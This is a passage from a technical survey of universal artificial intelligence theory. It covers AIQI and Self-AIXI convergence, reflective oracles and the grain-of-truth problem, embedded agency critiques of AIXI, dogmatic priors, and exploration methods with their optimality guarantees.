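They assume that the environment mixture ξ includes the true environment and that the policy mixture ζ includes the agent's own policy, including its random actions. Reflective oracles can provide such classes, as in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The joint predictions of ζ and ξ then merge with the true distribution on the agent's own histories. The random actions extend this result to other plans, and the rest of the proof is the same as for AIQI. The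 proof no longer needs the off-policy condition that Catt and colleagues had to assume.

Self-AIXI does not round returns, cut them off after H steps or wait for them to arrive, so three of the five sources of loss either vanish or can be made arbitrarily small by taking a longer chain. The prediction error can also be made arbitrarily small, given enough time. Only the random actions leave a permanent loss, which is at most 2τ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and a total loss of 0.1, τ can be as high as 0.005, five times the theorem's limit for AIQI.

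The repaired agent no longer stays stuck with a low estimate of its chance of turning right at the fork. It had turned left four times, so ζ gave a right turn a probability of 0.1 and the agent preferred the safe reward of 0.3. With τ = 0.005, it now takes the path by accident about once in 400 rounds. When it reaches the fork, it nearly always turns right, because it knows that a right turn is rewarded. One right turn raises the predicted probability to 1.5/6 = 0.25, and a second raises it to 2.5/7 = 0.36, which is more than 0.3. After about 800 rounds on average, the agent therefore starts taking the path on purpose.

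This is compatible with the counterexample in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which concerns an agent that never acts at random. In that environment, an agent can go up or down. An agent that explores eventually goes down by chance, and its self-model can learn from what the agent does next.

### Learning from another policy's history

Both theorems concern histories that the agent produces itself. If AIQI takes over from another operator, it can fail even in a very simple environment and after any amount of data. Kim and Lee prove this with a construction whose smallest case is a game in rounds of two steps, with a reward only at the second step:

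| First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| b | either | 0.2 |
| a | a | 1 |
| a | b | 0 |

The best policy is to choose a every time. The previous operator starts half of the rounds with a, but then repeats it only one time in ten. In the operator's record, rounds that start with a earn 0.1 on average, and rounds that start with b earn 0.2. AIQI learns these averages correctly and starts with b. With γ = 0.5, its value at the start of a round is about 0.07, compared with 0.33 under the best policy.

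The record contained the information AIQI needed, because the reward was 1 every time the operator did repeat a. A model-based agent such as AIXI would learn this rule and combine it with a better second action of its own. AIXI's self-optimizing property goes back to Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002).

AIQI can fail in this way for any choice of N and τ. For each H, the proof uses a discount factor that makes H shorter than the near-optimality theorem requires, but the failure does not depend on H being too short. In the two-step game, a longer H only adds the same later rounds to the returns of both first actions.

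AIQI continues to learn after it takes over, so it may recover, but a long record can slow the recovery. Suppose its predictor averages past returns and the operator played 1,000 rounds, of which 500 started with a and 50 of those were rewarded. AIQI now repeats a whenever it starts with a, but it needs 63 such rounds before the average return for a exceeds 0.2. With τ = 0.001, it starts with a only once in 2,000 rounds, so recovery takes about 126,000 rounds. A predictor that detected the change of operator could adapt much sooner.

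In slides for a March 2026 talk, Kim and Lee suggest a different learning rule that might avoid the problem. Temporal-difference learning estimates an action's value from the next reward plus the agent's own estimate for the step after it. In the game, the agent could then value a first move of *a* by what it would do next itself, whatever the operator did. They leave the analysis to future work.

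### Experiments with AIQI-CTW

Kim and Lee used context tree weighting as the return-predictor to get a program that runs. The trees take as input the whole record of actions, percepts and inserted returns, but they learn to predict only the bits that encode returns. Kim compared this agent, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the problems that Veness and colleagues had used: biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random.

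| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIQI-CTW: H and N | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| AIQI-CTW: M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| AIQI-CTW: steps of experience | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW: simulations per action | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW: steps of experience | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both: depth of the context trees | 32 | 42 | 96 |

Kim and Lee ran each agent eight times on each problem and plotted a running average of its reward against elapsed time, without listing final scores. AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three problems. It needs far less computation per action. In rock-paper-scissors, it calculates the probabilities of nine returns for each of three actions, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 200 futures of up to four steps.

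The result shows that AIQI-CTW makes better use of limited computing time, at least on these problems. Because it had ten times as many steps, the result does not show whether it also learns more from the same experience. AIQI-CTW also explored for longer. Its probability of acting at random started at 0.999 and was multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, so it was still about 0.37 after 10,000 steps, when the MC-AIXI-CTW runs ended. It took about 46,000 steps to reach its minimum of 0.01. For a robot that moves slowly but has a fast computer, the number of steps may matter more than the time spent choosing each action.

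Kim and Lee took most of MC-AIXI-CTW's settings from Veness and colleagues, but they shortened its runs and reduced its simulations in the grid to keep the running time manageable. In Kuhn poker, for instance, MC-AIXI-CTW had 10,000 steps of experience instead of five million. They acknowledge that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

A comparison by elapsed time also depends on how efficiently the programs are written. Both agents used code from pyaixi, a Python version of MC-AIXI-CTW. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) announced a library that includes AIQI and reported that the library's version of MC-AIXI-CTW was faster than pyaixi in every configuration tested. A faster baseline would narrow AIQI-CTW's lead unless AIQI-CTW gained as much from the same improvements.

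The experiments do not test the convergence theorem, since their settings are far from the ones it requires. AIQI-CTW rounded returns to 9 or 13 levels and always acted at random at least 1% of the time. It also used N = H, which reduces the chain of inequalities to a single step. Kim and Lee regard the longer period as a device for the proof, and AIQI-CTW learned well without it.

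## Agents that must model themselves

The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI and AIQI both assume a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of its own behavior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 for players who learn about each other in a repeated game. They showed that players whose beliefs satisfy it end up close to a Nash equilibrium. It took 22 years to find a non-trivial class of strategies that meets the condition.

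### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian learner's predictions become accurate if its hypotheses include the process that generates its data. But when the data include the learner's own actions, that process includes the learner. The learner chooses its actions by consulting its mixture of hypotheses, so one of those hypotheses has to be a process that consults the same mixture.

Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to their own members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a player initially gives these strategies, a player who expects the opponent to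 use one of them can do no better than to use one too, for instance by defecting one round before the opponent probably will. But the class is of little use against any other kind of opponent.

Enlarging a hypothesis class by hand is circular, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. Suppose agent 2's hypotheses about agent 1 don't include agent 1's best policy. Adding that policy changes agent 2's mixture and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's hypotheses. Adding that one changes agent 1's best policy again. The class therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the agents that reason with it.

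The class of all programs is not a fixed point, because no program can compute the mixture over it. Giving the programs a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle. The best predictor for hypotheses that use the oracle needs a stronger one, and if the hypotheses get that oracle too, the predictor needs one that is stronger still.

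The underlying obstacle, which is also behind the proof that AIXI is incomputable, is that a program can do the opposite of what a predictor predicts. Suppose that a predictor P outputs the probability that a program will print 1, and that programs can run P. Someone can then write a program D that runs P on D's own code, prints 0 if the output is above 1/2, and otherwise prints 1. D always prints 0 if P outputs 0.9, and always prints 1 if P outputs 0.3 or even exactly 0.5. P is wrong about D in every case, so no predictor can be right about every program that can read its exact predictions.

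### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that never reveals an exact probability. It answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, print 1 with a probability greater than p?" T may use random bits and may consult the same oracle. Let q be the probability that T prints 1 on input x. The oracle always answers yes if q is greater than p and no if q is less than p. If they are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

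With such an oracle, D has to ask whether it prints 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Its behavior then depends on how often the oracle answers yes:

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Probability that D prints 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes or no, at random |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

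Only the row with 0.5 is consistent, so every reflective oracle must give each of the two possible answers to D's question with probability 0.5. D is then an ordinary random program that prints 1 half the time, and the oracle's description of it is correct.

A program can still find q to any desired precision by querying whether it exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow q to an interval of width 1/1024. This search uses only T's code and never runs T, so two programs can make queries about each other without an endless regress of simulations. But no program can confirm that q exactly equals a particular number, and this is enough to block the contradiction.

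The oracle also handles programs that never finish. If a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the probability q assigned to 1 can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the oracle. Every program then defines a complete probability distribution, which removes the semimeasures that complicate AIXI. The proof that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once uses a generalization of Kakutani's theorem, the fixed-point theorem used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

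### Agents inside their own hypothesis class

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses reflective oracles to build the class that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. The class consists of all policies that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle can produce, including every computable policy. It also includes a policy that serves as the mixture, because it gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

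A best reply to the mixture belongs to the class too, because the oracle gets around the problem of ties between actions. The agent can construct a program that prints "a" with probability

1/2 + (value of a − value of b)/2

and ask whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If a is worth 0.70 and b is worth 0.64, the probability is 0.53 and the oracle answers yes. If the values are tied, the probability is exactly 0.5 and the oracle answers at random, which does no harm because either action is optimal.

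Self-AIXI also chooses actions by comparing values, so the same construction puts its policy in the class its self-model covers. This satisfies the grain-of-truth assumption made by Catt and colleagues, but not their off-policy condition. Kim and Lee use the same construction for AIQI.

The class must contain a hypothesis that describes the agent's whole course of learning, not just its present skill. A policy is a function of the history, so "clumsy for the first thousand steps and competent afterwards" is a single policy. The agent can therefore improve without violating the condition, provided that a program with the oracle could produce the same improvement.

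Reflective oracles also explain why agents might randomize. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choices the opponent can predict loses every round. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, Bayesian players in the class who care mostly about the present round will come to show heads and tails about equally often, although neither is told to randomize.

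*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* argues that this is compatible with a 2001 theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that seems to contradict it. Adding a tiny random amount to each reward means that the two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so a rational player has no reason to randomize. The players then either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit what they have predicted. According to the paper, however, the class is countable and so excludes rewards shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle also has some freedom in completing the probabilities of programs that never finish, which is enough to make the two values exactly equal.

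The reply is sound, but it means the players randomize because their shared oracle produces a tie. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* concedes that it is hard to justify giving separate players the same oracle. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to model itself and its environment. The true environment doesn't have to use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.

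### What a limit-computable oracle offers a finite machine

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program that approximates one works through a fixed list of all possible questions. At stage k, it has a provisional oracle for the first k questions, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in these questions for k steps and checks that their output so far doesn't contradict the provisional answers. It then looks for a provisional oracle that also covers question k + 1 and changes the old answers by at most 2^(−k−1). If none passes the check, it returns to an earlier stage and tries a different provisional oracle there.

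Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the program goes back to any stage only finitely often, and its answer to every question converges. But even for ten questions and one output symbol, there are about 10³⁰ candidate provisional oracles, though the search may not have to visit most of them.

As with AIXI's values, the program can't tell when an answer is final, and if it has to discard one, it also loses everything it built on that answer. A different oracle can make matters worse, because when a program never finishes, an oracle may complete its probabilities in any way, including ways that no program could approximate.

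In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) nevertheless consider this an underappreciated route to approximating AIXI. If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle, another program can approximate the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, and keep improving with more time. For the original AIXI, nobody has proved this without allowing a small loss of value.

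A serious limitation, they note, is that reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. A finite machine that receives a faster processor can approximate the same oracle more closely. The theory describes the limit of this process, but not how much the slower machine should trust a decision that the faster one will make. Wyeth has come to doubt that the theory of AIXI can address such questions directly, because an agent with unlimited computing power would have no use for a calculator or scratch paper.

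### The case against an embodied AIXItl

A real agent's computer takes up space, gives off heat and stores its program where others may be able to read it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, argued informally that AIXItl would fail for reasons like these. They illustrated this with a game in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots whose programs are part of the simulation.

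In the game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's machine plainly show that Rob is about to drop its cargo and then wait. A short handwritten program can set the registers to show this and win. AIXItl controls only the output register and runs the same program at every step, so it never gets the $100, however high its limits are and however often it plays.

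AIXItl's optimality theorem does not rule out the handwritten program outperforming AIXItl. The theorem treats programs only as things that read a history and return an action. The handwritten program wins because of its registers, which the theorem does not cover.

Omega's demand is artificial, but the heat from computing could cause a similar problem. In another MIRI game, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but working out how takes a long computation. The partner measures Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up, which leaves both players with 1 point. Rob's best strategy is to cooperate without running that computation. AIXItl runs about 2^l programs before every action, so it would heat up and its partner would defect.

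One reply adds a backup to the earlier proposal of connecting AIXItl's output to its code. The machine saves its state, runs AIXItl's output as a program in a language where every program halts, and then restores the saved state. Picking a program is then an ordinary action for AIXItl, so it can learn to arrange the registers as Omega wishes. This refutes the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never change its own code. But AIXItl's model of its environment doesn't include its dependence on the backup, and the machine still heats up before every move.

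Participants also debated whether AIXI could at least learn that it has a body. One argued that it could, because its hypotheses include detailed simulations of a room containing a robot, including the robot's camera, wiring and a close approximation of its computer. Such a simulation gains weight if it predicts AIXI's percepts well. The critics replied that AIXI would still not treat the robot's computer as the source of its own decisions. Its formula inserts AIXI's planned action at every future step, whatever has happened to the simulated robot by then. AIXI might predict that a cosmic ray will corrupt the robot's memory and do nothing to prevent it, because its formula assumes that it will keep choosing well.

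Some of AIXI's hypotheses describe a world that stops responding to its actions and responds to those of a physical copy instead. The critics granted this, but they saw no reason why AIXI would give these hypotheses much weight before such a change had happened. Similarly, AIXItl has fixed limits on time and program length, and it cannot represent the possibility that a faster or damaged machine will make its future choices.

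### Which failures Wyeth and Hutter could prove

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the whole history, so that the same hypotheses must explain both the actions and the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers usually assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved this. The suspected reason is that AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the class lacks a "grain of truth", meaning a hypothesis that generates the complete history.

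Wyeth and Hutter tested this on an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule quickly, because it takes the actions as given and a very short program predicts the rewards. For joint AIXI, they show that there is a sequence of actions after which its predictor never learns the rule and keeps returning to predictions that give the correct reward a probability well below 1.

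An adversary has to choose these actions, using the predictor's forecasts. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. It seems unlikely in this environment, since the best policy is to choose 1 every time. The complete history is then an endless string of ones, which Solomonoff's predictor learns easily.

Normalizing the predictor, which means scaling the probabilities it assigns to the possible rewards so that they always add up to 1, also removes the failure. The normalized predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. The original predictor therefore fails because it assigns too much probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong reward. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.001 to the wrong one, and 0.399 to the end of the sequence. Normalizing raises the probability of the correct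 reward to 0.998.

Nobody knows whether normalization is enough in environments with random percepts, but Kusum shows that a reflective oracle is enough. Let ξ be the mixture over all programs with access to the oracle. Suppose a rule predicts every reward from the action before it but doesn't predict the actions. Combining the rule's reward predictions with ξ's own action forecasts gives a full hypothesis about the history. Programs with access to the oracle can compute ξ's forecasts, so this hypothesis is in the mixture, and ξ can never predict much worse than it overall. Both make the same forecasts about the actions, so ξ can do worse only on the rewards.

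| Predictor of the whole history | Percepts follow a deterministic rule | Percepts are random, with computable probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | Can fail | Can fail |
| Solomonoff's predictor, normalized | Learns the rule | Unknown |
| Mixture with a reflective oracle | Learns the rule | Learns the probabilities |

Kusum's bound depends on the length of the rule. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a constant that depends on the predictor, ξ gives the correct reward a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the history becomes. For random rewards, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most

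100 · ln 2 / (2 · 0.1²) ≈ 3,466

This is useful for an agent that changes as it learns, because the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its actions. The agent's skill may grow, collapse or depend on events that no program could generate, and the agent will still learn how the world responds. However, the result covers only the actions the agent takes.

Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps giving forecasts between 70% and 80%, then in the long run the share of those events that happen is within that range or close to it. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of the range. The result also applies to forecasts of the agent's own success. But calibration alone is a weak property, since someone who always forecasts 50% for an event that happens every other day is perfectly calibrated.

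### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines the joint predictor with a reflective oracle and with Self-AIXI's method of choosing only the current action. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, is part of its own hypothesis class, so its predictions become accurate on its own histories.

Wyeth does not find the thermometer game convincing as an objection to AIXI. An approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs can learn that some of them cause heat. If it has no such control, the test is unfair. Wyeth proposes a harder version in which the heat makes the agent carry out actions it did not choose, as the radiation does in the example of the robot at a nuclear accident.

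How an agent copes with such errors depends on what its history records. If the history contains the actions the agent chose, the errors are part of how the environment responds, and AIXI can learn about them. But if it contains the actions the machine carried out, AIXI cannot explain the errors, because it plans its actions and never predicts them. Self-reflective AIXI does predict its actions, so it can learn that it tends to make errors in hot rooms.

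Wyeth considers several kinds of error. If there is a small, equal chance of switching to each other action, self-reflective AIXI still chooses the best action. If its choice has no effect, all choices are equally good. If the errors give every action at least some fixed chance at every step, the agent's estimates for all actions become accurate and its choices become nearly optimal. The errors then have the same effect as AIQI's deliberate random actions.

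Self-reflective AIXI does badly if the errors are systematic. Suppose two wires are crossed, so that the robot turns right whenever the agent chooses left. Self-reflective AIXI works out that turning left would be better, so it chooses left and the robot turns right every time. Wyeth accepts this because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to happen, but for an engineer it would be a serious defect. Hardened AIXI, an earlier variant by Wyeth and Hutter, recalculates which actions it had chosen at each step, so it can discover the crossed wires and choose right in order to turn left.

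Self-reflective AIXI has an advantage when an agent's abilities change, because gains and losses of skill appear in the agent's record as changes in what it does. The agent can learn that it has become less reliable without knowing why. But it can also underestimate itself, as Self-AIXI does at the fork.

An agent that reads its own code might become almost certain of its next action. To evaluate any other action, it would have to predict what follows from an event it considers nearly impossible. The calculation never divides by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history some positive probability. But Wyeth leaves open whether the predictions remain sensible as that probability shrinks.

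### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the joint approach furthest, mainly for worlds with several learning agents. Each hypothesis is a universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent revises its beliefs after every action as well as every percept, so it treats its own behavior as evidence about the rest of the world.

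This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its own choice as irrelevant to the copy's choice expects 0.3 more from defecting than from cooperating, whatever it thinks the copy will do. An agent that believes the copy will match its choice with probability 0.9 expects 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63 from cooperating and 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.37 from defecting, so it cooperates.

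A preference for simple universes encourages such beliefs. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

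Wyeth finds less of a difference between joint and separate beliefs. With a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures for actions and percepts assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent with either kind of belief can therefore learn whether it is part of its world. This result determines what the agents predict in the long run on their own histories, but not what they predict would follow from an action they may never take, and the game against a copy depends on that.

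The convergence theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has the same gap. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, each eventually plays a nearly best response to its own beliefs. Without further conditions, these beliefs may still be wrong about untried actions, including about how similar the other agents are.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the reflective-oracle construction to universes to obtain the grain of truth. It also proves the existence of an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use directly. In a related result by Kusum, the predictor's forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. The construction stores the hypotheses in the forecasts made after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. For example, a probability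 of 0.6 is stored as a forecast of 1/3 + 0.6/3, or about 0.53. No sequence begins with more than one of these histories, so storing the information changes at most one forecast that the predictor has to make.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes an agent that plans only one step ahead, like Self-AIXI, but with a joint model. Because the model learns to predict the agent's small improvements, the agent can expect to keep improving. Suppose the agent can take a safe reward of 0.75 or attempt a task that gives a reward of 1 for success, and its success rates in three rounds of practice were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A learner that averages its past results expects 0.6 and takes the safe reward. An agent that gives enough weight to universes in which it improves steadily expects about 0.8 from the next round and keeps practicing.

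If its prior favors universes in which it gives up after the first failure, the same agent may never attempt the task, like the agent in the earlier counterexample that keeps going up.

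## Misleading priors, traps and exploration

A program that approaches AIXI inherits AIXI's prior, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. In prediction, this choice does little lasting harm, because Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic computable sequence, and switching to another machine changes the limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent may never learn what would have followed from an action it avoids, whereas a predictor sees every mistake it makes.

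### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment ν that punishes disobedience. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same percepts as an ordinary universal mixture ξ, with the same probabilities. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

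Because ξ is still part of the mixture, every computable environment keeps a positive starting weight, and ξ′ is a valid mixture for AIXI.

While the agent obeys, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can distinguish them. The agent therefore keeps assigning ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure that it would receive no further reward after disobeying. Disobeying is worth at most 0.01/1.01, even if it would lead to the maximum reward under ξ. Obeying is worth whatever π earns in ξ, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

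This takes only a small change to the prior. With ε = 0.01, the new machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run any program written for the old one. Yet the effect can be drastic. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with this dogmatic prior does worse than guessing at random. (If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat has no force, and AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction.)

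Another prior makes AIXI indifferent, meaning that every policy is optimal. If only rewards from the first m steps count, the machine that defines the prior can scramble the agent's actions with m random bits, so that the actions don't affect the probabilities of its percepts.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that none exists. One could also require that the machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs, but someone has to choose the reference machine. The dogmatic machine for a simple policy like "do nothing" might also pass this test.

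### What is left of AIXI's optimality

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is still Bayes-optimal, because Bayes-optimality is measured under the agent's own prior. Its Legg-Hutter intelligence score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is based on a different universal Turing machine. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can get almost the highest possible score under some choice of machine.

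Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this criterion can't single out AIXI, even though it seems objective because it involves no weights. To see why, take any policy π and suppose another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. At some point the two must choose differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes the same choice as π and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

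The self-optimizing theorem does not help either, because no policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The prior stops mattering in some narrower classes. If the agent can observe its state, can get from any state to any other, and looks ever further ahead as it ages, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

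An agent can also stop exploring under a prior that nobody designed to mislead it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that action 1 will never give a reward, and spreads the rest over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with less weight on later steps.

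With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start and continuing only if it gives a reward is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it then assigns probability 102/103 to action 1 never giving a reward. Another try is now worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 forever. If action 1 starts giving a reward at step 1,000, the agent will get half of what it could.

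### Why a deterministic policy fails

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves the broader result that Kim and Lee cite, which covers every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not.

In their environment, going up gives a reward of 0.5 and going down gives nothing. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Whenever the policy is about to go down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.9³ · 0.5, or about 0.36. Its value has to converge to 0.5, so after some step T it never goes down three times in a row.

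A second environment is identical up to step T. After that, the third consecutive step down gives a reward of 1, as does every further step down until the agent goes up. The policy never takes a third consecutive step down after T, so it produces the same history in both environments. Its value is at most 0.5, while the value of going down permanently is 0.9² = 0.81. For other discount factors, the same construction gives a gap of at least 1/4.

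A randomized policy can avoid this problem. If it has only a small chance of going down three times, its value stays close to 0.5, because the value averages over what the agent may do. This chance can shrink towards zero while the agent still explores infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Such an agent explores about seven times on average between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

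But no deterministic program can reach even weak asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. As in the proof that AIXI is incomputable, an environment can run a copy of the program and reward only the actions it doesn't choose. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a modified argument rules out strong asymptotic optimality for programs that use random bits. Real programs can therefore have these guarantees only in smaller classes of environments. This limit may be less serious than it sounds because, as Lattimore and Hutter point out, such an environment is about as complex as the program it defeats, and the world is not generally designed to defeat one particular agent. The limit could be a problem if the environment contains other learning agents.

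Patience makes exploration harder. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which is close to the 1/t² scheme described earlier, an agent at step t may have to take t bad steps in a row to reach a valuable reward. To keep checking for such rewards, the agent would have to spend a fixed fraction of its life on bad steps. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal under this discounting.

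### Ways to explore enough

Researchers have proposed several kinds of exploration, with different guarantees.

| Method | When and how it explores | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | With probability 1/t at step t, starts about log t random actions | Weakly asymptotically optimal | Deterministic computable environments; geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Seeks information whenever the expected gain is above a falling threshold | Weakly asymptotically optimal | Computable environments, which may be random; effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
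| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment from its beliefs and acts optimally for it | Asymptotically optimal in mean | Any countable class that includes the true environment |
| Inq | Seeks information, with a probability that depends on the expected gain | Strongly asymptotically optimal | Computable environments, which may be random; bounded effective horizon |
| Random actions at a fixed rate | Acts at random with probability τ at every step | Strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, where ε depends on τ | A grain of truth |

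Lattimore and Hutter's random bursts have to get longer because no fixed length would uncover every hidden reward. Between bursts, their agent goes down a list of environments, picks the first one that fits its history, and acts as if it were true.

Thompson sampling draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, then draws again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why this works. An environment that predicts too much reward loses weight when the agent follows its best policy and gets less. One that predicts too little loses weight when the agent follows a better environment's policy and the reward exceeds the low prediction. Eventually most of the weight is on environments whose best policies are also good in the true one.

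Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean but not strongly asymptotically optimal. In their counterexample, the agent keeps testing a path that might have become valuable. After the first step, turning back would be worth γ/2, but the agent is committed to its plan and takes another step, which lowers its value to at most γ²/2. With γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 each time, and this happens infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The paper leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, although both papers by Cohen, Catt and Hutter list it as such.

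Convergence in mean doesn't account for the reward the agent lost along the way. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per step, compared with following the best policy from the start, also goes to zero under further conditions, mainly that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This requirement is very demanding with geometric discounting, because recovery has to become faster and faster.

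Even in safe environments, Thompson sampling can explore more than the agent's goals justify. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.95, one of 100 others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay with the machine that pays 0.95. Thompson sampling tries about 50 others on average before it finds the best one. It then needs about 950 steps to make up for the rewards it missed, which is far longer than the agent's effective horizon.

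Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, measures how much an experiment would change its beliefs. If two environments are equally likely and an action would reveal which is true, the expected information gain is one bit. If the agent is 99% sure, the gain is 0.08 bits. Inq considers experiments, or "expeditions", of every length m. It follows each step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)), and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action. It decides at each step whether to continue, so that long expeditions do not repeatedly and greatly reduce its value.

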